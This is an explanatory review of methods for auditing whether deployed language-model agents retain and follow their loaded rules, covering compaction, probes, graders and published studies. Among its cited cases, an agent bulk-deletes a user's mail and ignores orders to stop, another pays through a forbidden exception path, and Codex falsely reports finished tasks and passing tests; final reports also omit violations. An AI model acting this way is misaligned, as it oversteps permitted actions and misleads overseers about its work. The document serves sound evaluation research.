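# Sampling-based audits of whether deployed language-model agents still follow their loaded rules

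## What it means for an agent to retain a rule

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a mail client or a file editor, reads the result, and continues until the work is done. A deployed agent is one in real use, acting over many steps under its operator's instructions. For example, a company might connect an office assistant to its mail, calendar and shared files. One of the assistant's instructions is never to send email to an address outside the company. An auditor wants to know whether the assistant still follows that rule after several hundred steps of other work.

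The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. At every step, the surrounding software gives it a text, called the context, which contains standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier tool calls. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. The software adds a loaded rule to the context from a system prompt (the operator's opening instructions), a file, or notes saved in earlier sessions. Because the rule exists for the agent only as words in the context, it is more fragile than a habit learned in training, which is stored in the model's weights.

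The practice is easy to study in software projects because many of their instruction files are public. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories for two such files: AGENTS.md, an open format described on its own site as a README for agents, and CLAUDE.md, the file used by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. At least one of the files was present in 26.3% of the repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. Language-model annotators found at least one rule in 98.2% of the sets and at least one prohibition in 77.8%. A human reviewer agreed with the annotators on whether a statement was a description or a rule 82–83% of the time, but agreed on its subject half the time or less, so the counts of rules deserve more trust than the counts by topic.

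Two features of modern agents complicate what it means to retain a rule. When the history grows too long for the context window, the software summarizes or drops older parts, which is called compaction. An agent can also pass part of its task to a sub-agent, which usually works in its own context.

### Loaded, present, recallable, followed

"The assistant broke the email rule" can describe four different events. The software may never have loaded the rule, or it may have loaded the rule and later removed it. The rule may still be loaded, but the agent cannot state it when asked. Or the agent may state the rule correctly and send the email anyway.

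A rule can be written in a file and still not be loaded. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading the shared file in that developer's sessions, perhaps without the developer noticing. Claude Code also keeps an index of notes from earlier sessions, but loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. If the office assistant worked the same way and its email rule were on line 230, the assistant would start every day without that rule.

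An agent can also lose a loaded rule. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process and began deleting mail in bulk. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue. The lost instruction explains only part of the event, because the agent kept going after she typed new orders to stop.

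The useful evidence on rules that stay in the context comes from an experiment in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026). Zhu and Yuan gave seven models a standing rule early in a dialogue, let the conversation move on, and then tested whether the next answer obeyed it. Whenever an answer failed, they copied the dialogue up to that point and asked the model to restate the rule in the copy, so that the question could not act as a reminder in the scored conversation. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model correctly restated the rule it had broken. In the other 9, it could not restate the rule, even though the rule was still in the dialogue. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the split is similar for the remaining models, which restated the rule correctly in 27 of their 32 failures.

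Zhu and Yuan also name the reverse case, in which a model follows a rule it cannot state. An agent that passes a later check may therefore still fail an earlier one, so an auditor has to test each separately.

An audit needs to check separately whether each agent in a system has the rule, can recall it and follows it. Claude Code, for instance, does not load the main conversation's saved notes into sub-agents, except for a "fork", which inherits the whole parent conversation. If the office assistant hands "arrange delivery with the supplier" to a sub-agent, the assistant can have the email rule in its context, recall it and follow it, while the sub-agent writes to the supplier without the rule in its context.

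### Adherence and retention loss

An applicable occasion is a moment in the agent's work when a given rule requires or forbids something. A violation is an applicable occasion on which the agent breaks the rule. Adherence is the share of applicable occasions on which the agent follows the rule. If the office assistant has a reason to send an outside email on 50 occasions when the rule forbids it, and sends one on 15 of them, its adherence is 35/50, or 70%.

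Retention loss needs a comparison:

retention loss = (violation rate in a later context) − (violation rate on the same test in a fresh session with the rule just loaded)

If the same 50 tests yield 2 violations in a fresh session, the loss is 30% − 4% = 26 percentage points. If the fresh session also yields 15 violations, the loss is zero, even though the assistant writes to outsiders in 30% of the tests. A rule that the agent breaks from the start is an adherence failure, not a retention loss. Reloading a rule can at best restore the behavior of a fresh session, so a rule that fails in a fresh session needs clearer wording or a block in the software. Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and points users who need a guarantee to hooks, which are scripts that run whatever the model decides.

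An auditor needs to use the same test early and late because late work is often harder, and comparing Monday's easy requests with Thursday's awkward ones will mistake difficulty for loss of the rule. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ended every debugging session with the same request for an incident report, at depths from turn 5 to turn 25. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. The violation rate for the ban was already 27% at turn 5, only three turns after the model had read the rules, and without a measurement from a fresh session nobody can tell how much of that 27% was loss. These were also formatting rules, and whether a ban on outside email would decay at the same pace is an open question.

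Published usage varies, and figures from different papers rarely measure the same thing. Zhu and Yuan's headline score, "strict joint retention", requires an answer both to obey the rule and to complete the current request, so an incomplete answer that obeys the rule counts as a failure to retain. Averaged over models, the score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. By the definitions used here, that is a moderate failure rate with almost no retention loss on average, because most of the failure rate was already present at turn 3. In other papers, "adherence" can mean a grade on a scale rather than a share of occasions.

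### Hard cases

An agent can restate a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models revise research proposals under repeated requests such as "make it more novel", and asked them along the way to restate the brief's fixed constraints. Their restatements were 97.3% accurate. Yet the share of these runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly and still failed one ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% by model when Claude Opus 4.6 graded them, and from 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 did. Adherence was scored from 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as a failure. Under the Opus grader, about nine in ten of the failing runs had stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. The brief also stayed in the context throughout, so the restatements show that the models could read the constraints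 but don't test whether they remembered them.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives a blunter example from office work. An agent handling research grants had a payment with only one of its two required signatures. Its written procedure included an exception path, but only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. After a second prompt to continue, the agent quoted that restriction and then paid through the exception path anyway. When the user stated the same rule directly, the same model still had not paid after six such prompts. This is a single pair of runs, but reciting a rule clearly does not count as following it, so an audit that questions the agent about its instructions tests only recall.

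The opposite problem is an agent that would behave the same way without the rule. If the office assistant's model is wary of writing to strangers by default, it may score 96% both with and without the email rule, and the auditor can't tell from that score whether it retained the rule. The auditor therefore runs the same tests with the rule deleted to get a no-rule baseline. The invented figures below, each from 50 tests, show how an auditor uses the three violation rates together.

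| No rule | Fresh session | Later context | Later adherence | Retention loss | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 30% | 70% | 26 points | The rule works when new and has partly worn off |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 0 | The rule half works, and did so from the start |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | The rule has no effect |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 96% | 0 | The agent behaves well with or without the rule |

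The baseline also gives a rough upper limit on the loss. An agent that had lost the rule entirely should behave as if it had never had it, so the assistant in the top row could lose at most 60% − 4% = 56 percentage points, and it has lost a little under half of that. This limit holds only if a long context does not itself change how the agent behaves without the rule, which is a reason to run the baseline in the later context as well.

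This comparison has a precedent in *The Compliance Trap* (2026), which judges whether an agent has followed a recommendation in its memory by comparing its action with the one from a paired run without that memory. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a conversational agent across two studies, provides a field example. Only the second study's system prompt included an instruction to challenge users, but the agent did so about 1% of the time in both studies. The participants also changed between the studies, so the comparison is loose, but the result looks like the table's third row, where an instruction never took hold and so could not be lost.

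If nobody gives the assistant a reason to write outside the company all week, the rule has no applicable occasions and adherence is 0/0, which is undefined. Recording it as 100% would credit the agent for following a rule that was never tested. Many rules are narrow enough for this to matter. In Zarzycki's sample, 54.7% of repositories had instructions tied to a particular moment in the workflow. Counting every message as an occasion hides how rarely a rule applies. If the assistant sends two outside emails on ten tempting occasions, its adherence is 80%, but calculated over all 410 messages it sent that week, nearly all of them to colleagues about routine matters, it is 99.5%. The remedy is a probe, a test situation built so that the chosen rule applies.

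A rule that drops out of context and later returns is harder to classify. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, but it reloads instruction files in subdirectories only when the agent next opens a file there, and an instruction given only in conversation may not return at all. If the email rule is in a subdirectory file, the assistant works without it between the compaction and the reload, and may email a customer during that time. A probe an hour later would show the rule back in place and zero loss, which is correct for that later context because retention loss belongs to a particular context and not to the agent as a whole. The auditor therefore has to note whether the rule was present on each occasion, and probes should fall inside such gaps as well as after them. The definition also attributes the gap to the whole system, including the software that manages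 the model's context, which seems right because the customer receives the email whichever part caused the gap.

### Behavioral state decay

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for cases where requirements, earlier discoveries and failed attempts stop influencing an agent's next decision, even though they may still be in the context window. The term is broader than retention loss because it covers facts and unfinished goals as well as rules. In one of the paper's cases, which is close to the office assistant's situation, an airline agent paid compensation based on a customer's claim to Gold status, even though a tool result had shown that the customer was an ordinary member.

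Their remedy was a second model that watches the work and inserts a short reminder when it judges one useful. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks with written policies. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 2.5 points on each. This fits the idea that the agent still had the information but had stopped using it. The evidence about rules is indirect, though, because the scores measure task success, which a reminder can also improve by adding a new inference about what to do next.

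*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures in more than 3,100 agent runs and separates "memory limitation" from "catastrophic forgetting" of constraints, though one run can carry both labels. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. Such labels describe a failed run after the fact, but identifying retention loss also requires evidence that the same agent would have kept the constraint in a fresh session.

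### The outline of an audit

Most operators cannot check everything, so auditors sample. Testing 40 rules 50 times in each of three conditions (in a fresh session, in a later context, and without the rule) takes 6,000 runs for one agent at one stage of its work.

The auditor first breaks the instructions into a list of separate, testable rules, which statisticians would call the sampling frame. From this list the auditor draws a first-stage sample of rules and occasions, and fixes it before seeing any result. Probes test each sampled rule, and a grader, which may be a script, a model or a person, decides whether the agent violated it. If a check fails, the auditor widens it to more rules, occasions or agents. The auditor then looks for the cause, chiefly by replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded point with one thing changed. For example, if the office assistant wrote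 to a supplier after a compaction, the auditor can restart it from just before the message with the email rule put back, and see whether it still sends the message. Studies of agents support the listing, testing and replaying of rules. The theory of sampling and widening comes mostly from survey statistics and factory quality control, where the inspected items, unlike agents, do not change their behavior during the day.

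## Turning instructions into a list of testable rules

One sentence of an instruction file often contains several rules. Suppose the office assistant's file has this line: "Don't email anyone outside the company without a manager's approval, keep customer data out of anything you do send them, and log each outside email in the tracking sheet the same day." An auditor who treats the line as one rule can learn that the assistant broke it, but not which part.

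To split an instruction into testable rules, the auditor writes down three things for each rule: the trigger (the situation where it applies), the act it requires or forbids, and the evidence that would show a violation.

| Rule | Trigger | Act | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant has a reason to email an outsider, and no manager has approved it | Forbidden: sending the email | The mail log contains the message and no earlier approval |
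| 2 | The assistant writes to an outsider | Forbidden: including customer data | A customer's name, contact details or orders appear in the text or an attachment |
| 3 | The assistant has sent an email to an outsider | Required: adding a row to the tracking sheet | The sheet has no matching row at midnight |

How an auditor splits instructions into rules affects the score. Suppose one line tells an assistant to send only approved emails, leave customer data out of them, and log each one. If the assistant does the first two but never logs an email, its average adherence is 67% when the auditor scores three separate rules and 0% when the auditor scores the whole line as one rule. Two audits of the same agent are therefore comparable only if they split the instructions the same way.

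The exception for approved emails needs its own tests. A manager's approval allows the assistant to write but doesn't require it to, so a refusal would be unhelpful but not a violation. But if the assistant refused to write to any outsider, it would pass every test of rule 1, and rules 2 and 3 would never apply. Splitting the instructions also raises questions that only the operator can answer, such as whether a calendar invitation counts as an email and whether one approval covers the whole exchange. The auditor should settle these before seeing any results, when nobody knows which answers would make the assistant look better.

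Researchers who build automatic checks store rules in a similar form. In the benchmark from *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), each rule has an identifier, a severity, its text and a machine-readable check. The checker replays the run against a fresh copy of the environment, so it evaluates each trigger using the facts at the time the agent acted. For the office assistant, an approval that arrived an hour after the email would not count. The benchmark also tests whether an agent applies a rule where it doesn't belong, by including a routine account opening that the agent must not escalate.

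It also helps to keep the original sentence next to each rule, as *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) does. The paper reports that three of its machine-readable conditions differ from the policy sentences behind them, which a reader could not detect from the conditions alone. *TellOnce* (2026), which describes a system that turns users' corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, also tests each rule's check before using it. A model writes examples in which the agent follows the rule, breaks it, or never meets its trigger. A second model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The system uses the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

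### From instruction files to measured rules

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) applied this process to real software projects. They collected 621 distinct versions of instruction files for the coding agents GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They linked the files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that the agents made in 268 repositories.

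A language model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It kept the 6,552 that it judged explicit (stated directly), actionable (describing a concrete behavior) and observable (so that someone could judge compliance from the changed files alone). One of the researchers then read 84 snapshots in full, because an auditor needs to read whole files to find rules missing from the list. The model had missed only one of 2,114 genuine instructions, but it had judged too many instructions observable. The researcher found that 27.7% of the instructions in those files met all three criteria, while the model had passed 44.0% across all files, so 6,552 is an upper bound on the number of testable rules.

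Voria and colleagues then tried to turn each rule into a script that takes a commit and returns "complied" or "did not comply". For each rule, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. A script was accepted if it passed at least two pairs and if the pairs it passed overlapped by 60% or more with those passed by at least one other script. The researchers had first required exact agreement between scripts, but almost no rule met that standard in a pilot. With the 60% threshold, 4,123 rules (62.9%) got a script.

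A researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their rule. The most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as the requirement.

Finally, each script ran only on commits that touched a relevant type of file. Without this filter, the measured compliance rates would have been far too high, because 62.3% of the accepted scripts pass commits that contain nothing for them to check. The agents never made a relevant commit for half of the scripted rules, which left 2,053 rules with a measured rate, or 13.8% of the original candidates.

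| Stage | Rules left | What drops out | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | | |
| Explicit and actionable | 8,726 | Background, hints and vague advice | The result covers only clearly written rules |
| Observable | 6,552 | Rules about process, such as "run the linter" | It covers what agents leave in files better than what they do along the way |
| Script accepted | 4,123 | Rules for which no script was good enough or no second script agreed | It covers security and management rules thinly, since fewer than half of them got scripts |
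| Relevant commit found | 2,053 | Rules about files that the agents did not touch | It favors rules that apply often |

Mean compliance over the 2,053 rules was 59.8%, but the agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some. Small samples explain part of this split. The median rule had three relevant commits, and the 26.3% of rules with just one could only score 0% or 100%. Yet even among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were always or never followed. Voria and colleagues conclude that checking a handful of rules gives little assurance about the rest, which directly affects how many rules an auditor should sample.

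Faulty scripts could also produce a split like this. A script that requires a file name from an example will fail nearly every commit, and a script that checks for the wrong kind of violation will pass nearly every one. Testing more commits per rule would not correct either error. Voria and colleagues recognize that the two errors push the average in opposite directions, but they could not determine the net effect. Because roughly three in ten scripts were wrong, the finding that many rules are ignored is more believable than the exact figure of 37.3%.

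The study's rates also measure only adherence. It had no runs without the rules, so the agents may have complied with some of them anyway. It also had no fresh-session comparison, so none of the non-compliance can be called retention loss. The scripts checked whole files, so they could attribute a violation to an agent when it was already there. Copilot averaged 66.0%, against 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, but the difference is also hard to interpret because the three agents' files contained different mixes of instructions.

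### Rules that developers train into models

Auditors have split much longer documents in the same way. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company wants its models to behave. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), researchers split the constitution into 205 testable tenets and the Model Spec into 197. They used an auditing agent called Petri to hold long conversations with the models, designed to provoke violations, and searched separately for failures that a single message could trigger. They then checked the flagged transcripts against the documents.

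Violation rates fell with each generation. On Anthropic's constitution, the rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and on OpenAI's Model Spec, from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. The researchers could not tell whether the drop came from training on the documents, better training in general, or models recognizing that they were being evaluated. The remaining failures included irreversible actions by agents and invented figures given with false precision.

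The method of splitting and probing also works for loaded rules, but the violation rates do not carry over, because developers train these documents into their models. Sonnet 4.6's 2.0% rate does not indicate how often an assistant built on it would ignore an email rule after a compaction. It also does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the scenarios were adversarial.

An earlier audit shows how much depends on how the rules are listed. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 46 statements from OpenAI's specification, while the later audit used 197 tenets, though the two teams may have worked from different versions. They also used 49 statements from Anthropic and 23 from Google, and wrote 20 test prompts for each statement. When each company's own model judged that company's answers, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The prompts were deliberately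 chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, so these scores depend partly on the mix of prompts.

A compound instruction can hide a conflict between its parts. OpenAI's statement on imminent harm tells the model to try to prevent the harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. The researchers blame the statement's wording, since CPR does prevent imminent harm. Splitting the statement into two rules would have exposed the conflict before any test, because a model can't fully satisfy both in an emergency.

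### Rules about manner

Many instructions describe an agent's general behavior without specifying anything that can be counted. The randomized trial behind *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* included both these and countable instructions. Participants reflected on their careers over four days, either by answering written questions or by talking to an agent running on GPT-4o. Researchers coded all 17,930 conversation turns with language models they had first tested against human coders.

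The agent mostly followed the countable rules in the second study's prompt. It kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. It did much worse on the dispositional rules, which describe a manner. Despite an instruction not to automatically validate everything the user said, the agent praised or reassured users in 51.7% of its turns, about as often after a minimal answer as after a thoughtful one. It also ignored another dispositional rule, which was to challenge users. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but the behavior was so rare that this hardly affects the conclusion.

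Agents did not always follow countable rules either. The first study's prompt required one question at a time and at least fifteen responses from the participant per session. The agent combined several questions in about 40% of its turns, and only 7% of sessions reached fifteen responses. In the second study, even compliance with the length limit, which the agent usually followed, fell during a session from 82% of replies early on to 62% after the fifteenth turn. This looks like retention loss, but the task also became more demanding, and nobody ran the late requests in a fresh session to separate the two effects.

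An auditor who listed only the rules that a script can check would have missed most of this agent's failures. Suppose the office assistant has 40 rules, and average adherence to the 25 that are easy to check is 90%. Its average over all 40 would be 56% if it never follows the other 15 and 94% if it always does, so the 90% figure may overstate adherence or slightly understate it. Readers can't work out that range if the auditor publishes "90%" without the number of untested rules. Voria and colleagues had worried that their scripts would favor superficial conventions, but rules about testing and architecture were slightly more likely than average to get a script.

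Rules about manner therefore belong on the list, with a person or a model as the grader. An operator can also rewrite them. For the rule against automatic praise, the researchers propose a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and none in a turn that asks for a decision. They don't promise that an agent will follow the new version any better, but failures would be visible. The new version is also a different rule, so an operator should not treat its results as results for the old one.

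### The wording that the agent reads

The trigger-and-act format is for the auditor, and the agent should keep reading the operator's original words. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters. They added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, requiring a marker comment under the first line of every Python function the agent added or modified. They worded the rule as a direct order, an order with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify... without"). A session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

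| Model | Direct order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than either order for the first three models, and Qwen3-Coder-Next did not follow the rule under any wording. An auditor who rewrote the office assistant's file as "if" statements before testing might therefore lower the compliance rate the audit is meant to measure.

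Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence per style, so a difference between styles may come from the particular sentences used. Their prohibition is also unusual because it expresses a required act through a double negative, so Sonnet 5's 17.3% doesn't reliably predict its result for a plain ban such as "never email outsiders". It is safer for an auditor to treat each result as applying only to the wording and model tested, and to test again when either changes.

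### Difficult entries

A vague rule such as "Be careful with suppliers" has no clear trigger and no clear violation. TellOnce sorts rules by how reliably they can be checked. It uses a script to check simple rules and a model to grade rules that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but can't be checked reliably, the agent still receives it, unchecked. If a rule's meaning remains ambiguous, TellOnce withholds it from the agent. An auditor can sort rules the same way but can't set the ambiguous ones aside, because the deployed agent will still read them. The auditor should keep them on the list, marked as untestable, and tell the operator.

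Suppose an assistant needs a manager's approval before it replies to a supplier, but another line in its file requires an answer to every supplier within an hour. If no manager is available in that hour, the assistant has to break one of the rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. The auditor should ask the operator which rule takes priority and narrow the conditions that trigger the other. If the operator can't say, the auditor should report the conflict as a finding and not count those cases against the agent under either rule.

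A rule that appears in both the system prompt and a file should have one entry on the list, since two entries would double its chance of selection and its weight in the average. The entry should record both locations, because a compaction may remove one copy and leave the other. Rules with different wording can also overlap. *PolicyGuard* (2026) splits an airline policy into single requirements, one of which is to deny requests that violate the policy, so an agent that grants a forbidden refund breaks both that rule and the rule on refunds. Merging all rules on the same topic, however, would combine distinct requirements. Voria and colleagues considered merging by topic but found that rules on naming, for example, could require different styles for methods, types and files.

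Instruction files often keep stale rules that the project has outgrown. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) used a script to extract every file path named in the instructions and flag those that had once existed but no longer did. Two coding agents then checked whether each flagged line still presented its path as current. This method catches only rules that mention a path, so an auditor would still have to ask the operator whether the other rules are current.

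Stale rules matter because agents obey them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with instruction files that no longer matched the code. Without the one-sentence remedy under test, 90.1% of the agents' 720 choices followed the stale file, and 4.2% followed the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. A literal count would rate this as excellent adherence, but a high score on stale rules is bad for the operator, so the auditor should report them separately.

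Some rules apply so seldom that ordinary records hardly test them. Of the 118 explicit and actionable security rules in the files that Voria and colleagues studied, only 18 had a measured rate. In the reflection trial, the fixed wording for participants in crisis was relevant in only a handful of turns. Operators often care most about these rare rules, so the list should record how often each rule is likely to apply and how serious a violation would be. The auditor can then deliberately include rare rules and write probes for them. For example, the office assistant might be required to forward every legal notice to the company's lawyer. A year of mail might contain only two such notices, so for a test of 50 the auditor would have to write the other 48.

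## Deciding whether a sampled rule was broken

An auditor can test a sampled rule by asking the agent about it, by giving the agent a probe, or by inspecting the agent's real work. Suppose the agent is an office assistant, 300 steps into its week, and the rule bans it from emailing outsiders without a manager's approval. The auditor can ask the assistant whom it may email, have a simulated supplier request a reply and see whether the assistant sends one without approval, or search the week's mail log for unapproved messages to outsiders.

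| Test | What a pass shows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the rule | The agent can state the rule at that moment | One model call and a short answer to grade |
| Probe | The agent followed the rule in a situation built to trigger it | Writing the situation, simulating the mailbox, several model calls per run, and grading |
| Inspecting real work | The agent followed the rule on the occasions that happened to arise | Few model calls, but access to private records and a lot of reading |

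### Asking the agent

Asking an agent about a rule takes little enough effort to do for every rule, but only a wrong answer is strong evidence of whether the agent follows it. *ICLWorld* (2026) tested agents on computer and robot tasks that they can hardly ever complete without knowing a particular rule, and asked them a multiple-choice question about that rule before each run. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly on computer tasks and 98.0% on robot tasks, but succeeded in only 57.7% and 19.6% of the matching runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and succeeded in 5.9% of the runs. Success after a wrong answer was rare, at 6% or less. Some runs probably failed because the agent was bad at the task, especially with robots, so the gap between correct answers and successful runs overstates how often agents broke a rule they knew.

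Studies of office-style work found similar results. In *Unfinished-Bench*, almost all violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, and in most of the runs the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents in *BABA-Bench* (2026) arrange care for patients and have a playbook that explains when they need consent. They opened it in 76% of runs, and agents that had read it still often acted without consent.

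Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke a rule is no safer. The final reports in *Unfinished-Bench* often left the violation out.

A question can also distort the next test. Asking about the email rule puts the subject of email at the end of the context, just before the agent's next decision. Studies disagree about how much such a reminder does. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), having agents report as they worked raised compliance with instructions about process from 0% to between 52% and 100% in five of six models, though this is a much heavier intervention than a single question. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested whether writing a decision rule into the prompt made three models follow it better, and found no reliable gain in any of them. One of the models seemed to know the rule already but apply it badly. An auditor therefore can't assume that a question has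 no effect, or correct the results for whatever effect it has.

The auditor can avoid this by questioning a copy of the session and then discarding it, as Zhu and Yuan did. The auditor saves the context at step 300, duplicates it, asks the question in the duplicate and records the answer. The real session continues from step 300 as if nobody had asked. Each question needs its own copy, because a question about customer data may hint at the answer to one about email.

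A duplicate of an agent needs its own mailbox, files and saved notes. Otherwise it might write a note about the auditor's question to shared memory, where the original agent would read it. If the auditor wants to know whether the rule is still in the context, the duplicate should also lose access to the instruction file, since an agent that can reopen the file will answer correctly either way. Probes need the same precautions, plus a simulated outside world so that an agent that fails a probe doesn't email a real supplier.

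### Giving the agent a probe

Probes take more work than questions, but they are the only one of these tests that an auditor can repeat unchanged in a fresh session, in a later context and without the rule loaded. Their results are misleading when the situation doesn't trigger the rule, or triggers it in a way no real user would.

Language models can write and run probes themselves. Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, built a tool that does this for custom instructions, the standing preferences that people give to chatbots. It works as a loop:

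1. An auditor model, GPT-5 Mini, receives the custom instruction and directions for testing it.
2. The auditor starts a conversation. The model under test gets the custom instruction as its system prompt, followed by the auditor's opening message.
3. The auditor reads the reply. It can send another message, start a new conversation, or flag the conversation as a possible violation.
4. The auditor keeps going, adapting its messages to earlier replies, until it ends the audit or reaches a limit of 20 calls.
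5. A person reviews the logs and the flagged conversations.

Clark and colleagues took 115 custom instructions that people had shared on Reddit and dropped those that asked for role-play or tried to get around safety measures. That left 65. The auditor started an average of 2.26 conversations per instruction and flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. (The abstract gives 86.4%, and counts conversations.)

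Two expert annotators then read the flagged conversations. Both saw a violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%, so neither agreed with the auditor in just over half. Cohen's kappa between the annotators, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.38. The paper lists their raw agreement as 61%, but the first two percentages imply about 74%.

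Some flags were wrong because the auditor had caused the violation. One user's instruction called for Australian spelling, but the auditor asked the model to reproduce American spellings verbatim, which it did. Another instruction asked for concise answers, but the auditor requested three paragraphs. The same thing could easily happen with the office assistant. If an auditor model playing the manager writes "please email the supplier today", it has given the approval that the rule requires, so the email is no longer a violation. The tool also found real failures. One user wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes answered the parenthesized questions in full.

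The 84.6% is not a violation rate, because the auditor adapts its messages until something goes wrong. This measures whether a search of that length can find a failure, and a longer search would find more. Nobody reviewed the unflagged conversations, so the number of missed violations is unknown. For an audit by sampling, this kind of adaptive loop is better suited to drafting probes, which a person then checks and fixes before the first-stage sample runs. Offscript also starts every conversation fresh. To measure retention, the auditor would have to start each one from a copy of the later session.

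A single probe per rule can overstate how well the agent follows it. *ICLWorld* attaches three versions of a rule to each task. GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the computer tasks under the separate versions, but only 37.8% under every version. Passing three tests is harder than passing one, which explains part of the drop. The versions also differed in how far they departed from what the agent would have done anyway. A probe in which the supplier's request is obviously spam would be a very easy test of the email rule.

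### Inspecting real work

The result of an inspection depends on which record the auditor reads. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents on constructed tasks but scored them as a careful inspector would, from records the agents could not change. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked through small three-step software projects with a 278-word rules file, with a neutral file of the same length, and with no file. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before the run, based verdicts on code changes, network logs and hidden tests, and treated anything an agent wrote about its own work only as a claim.

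Automatic checkers searched the finished code for the kinds of bugs the rules file was meant to prevent, and raised 31 flags. Dhuri read each flagged line without knowing which condition it came from, and all 31 were false alarms. For instance, the checker for inexact money comparisons had flagged comparisons of payment identifiers and row counts. The checkers had raised 11 flags without a file and 6 with the rules file, over almost the same number of projects, so an auditor who trusted them would have reported that the rules file nearly halved the bugs.

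The false alarms also weaken Dhuri's test of whether the rules' effect faded. In runs with the rules file, new flags per 100 added lines rose by 2.18 between the first and third steps, but the 95% interval (−0.08 to 4.96) includes zero. Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret as fading, because every flag that remained in the finished code was false.

Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

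Two rules in the file explain this. One required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other required them to make any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment call, "idempotent", so that repeating it has no further effect, by making callers send an identifying key with each request. Codex applied the key requirement to operations that the tasks had not mentioned, and passed the matching tests it wrote itself. The hidden tests never sent a key. Dhuri considers Codex's choice defensible because the file also required agents to resolve ambiguity by taking the strictest reading consistent with the task.

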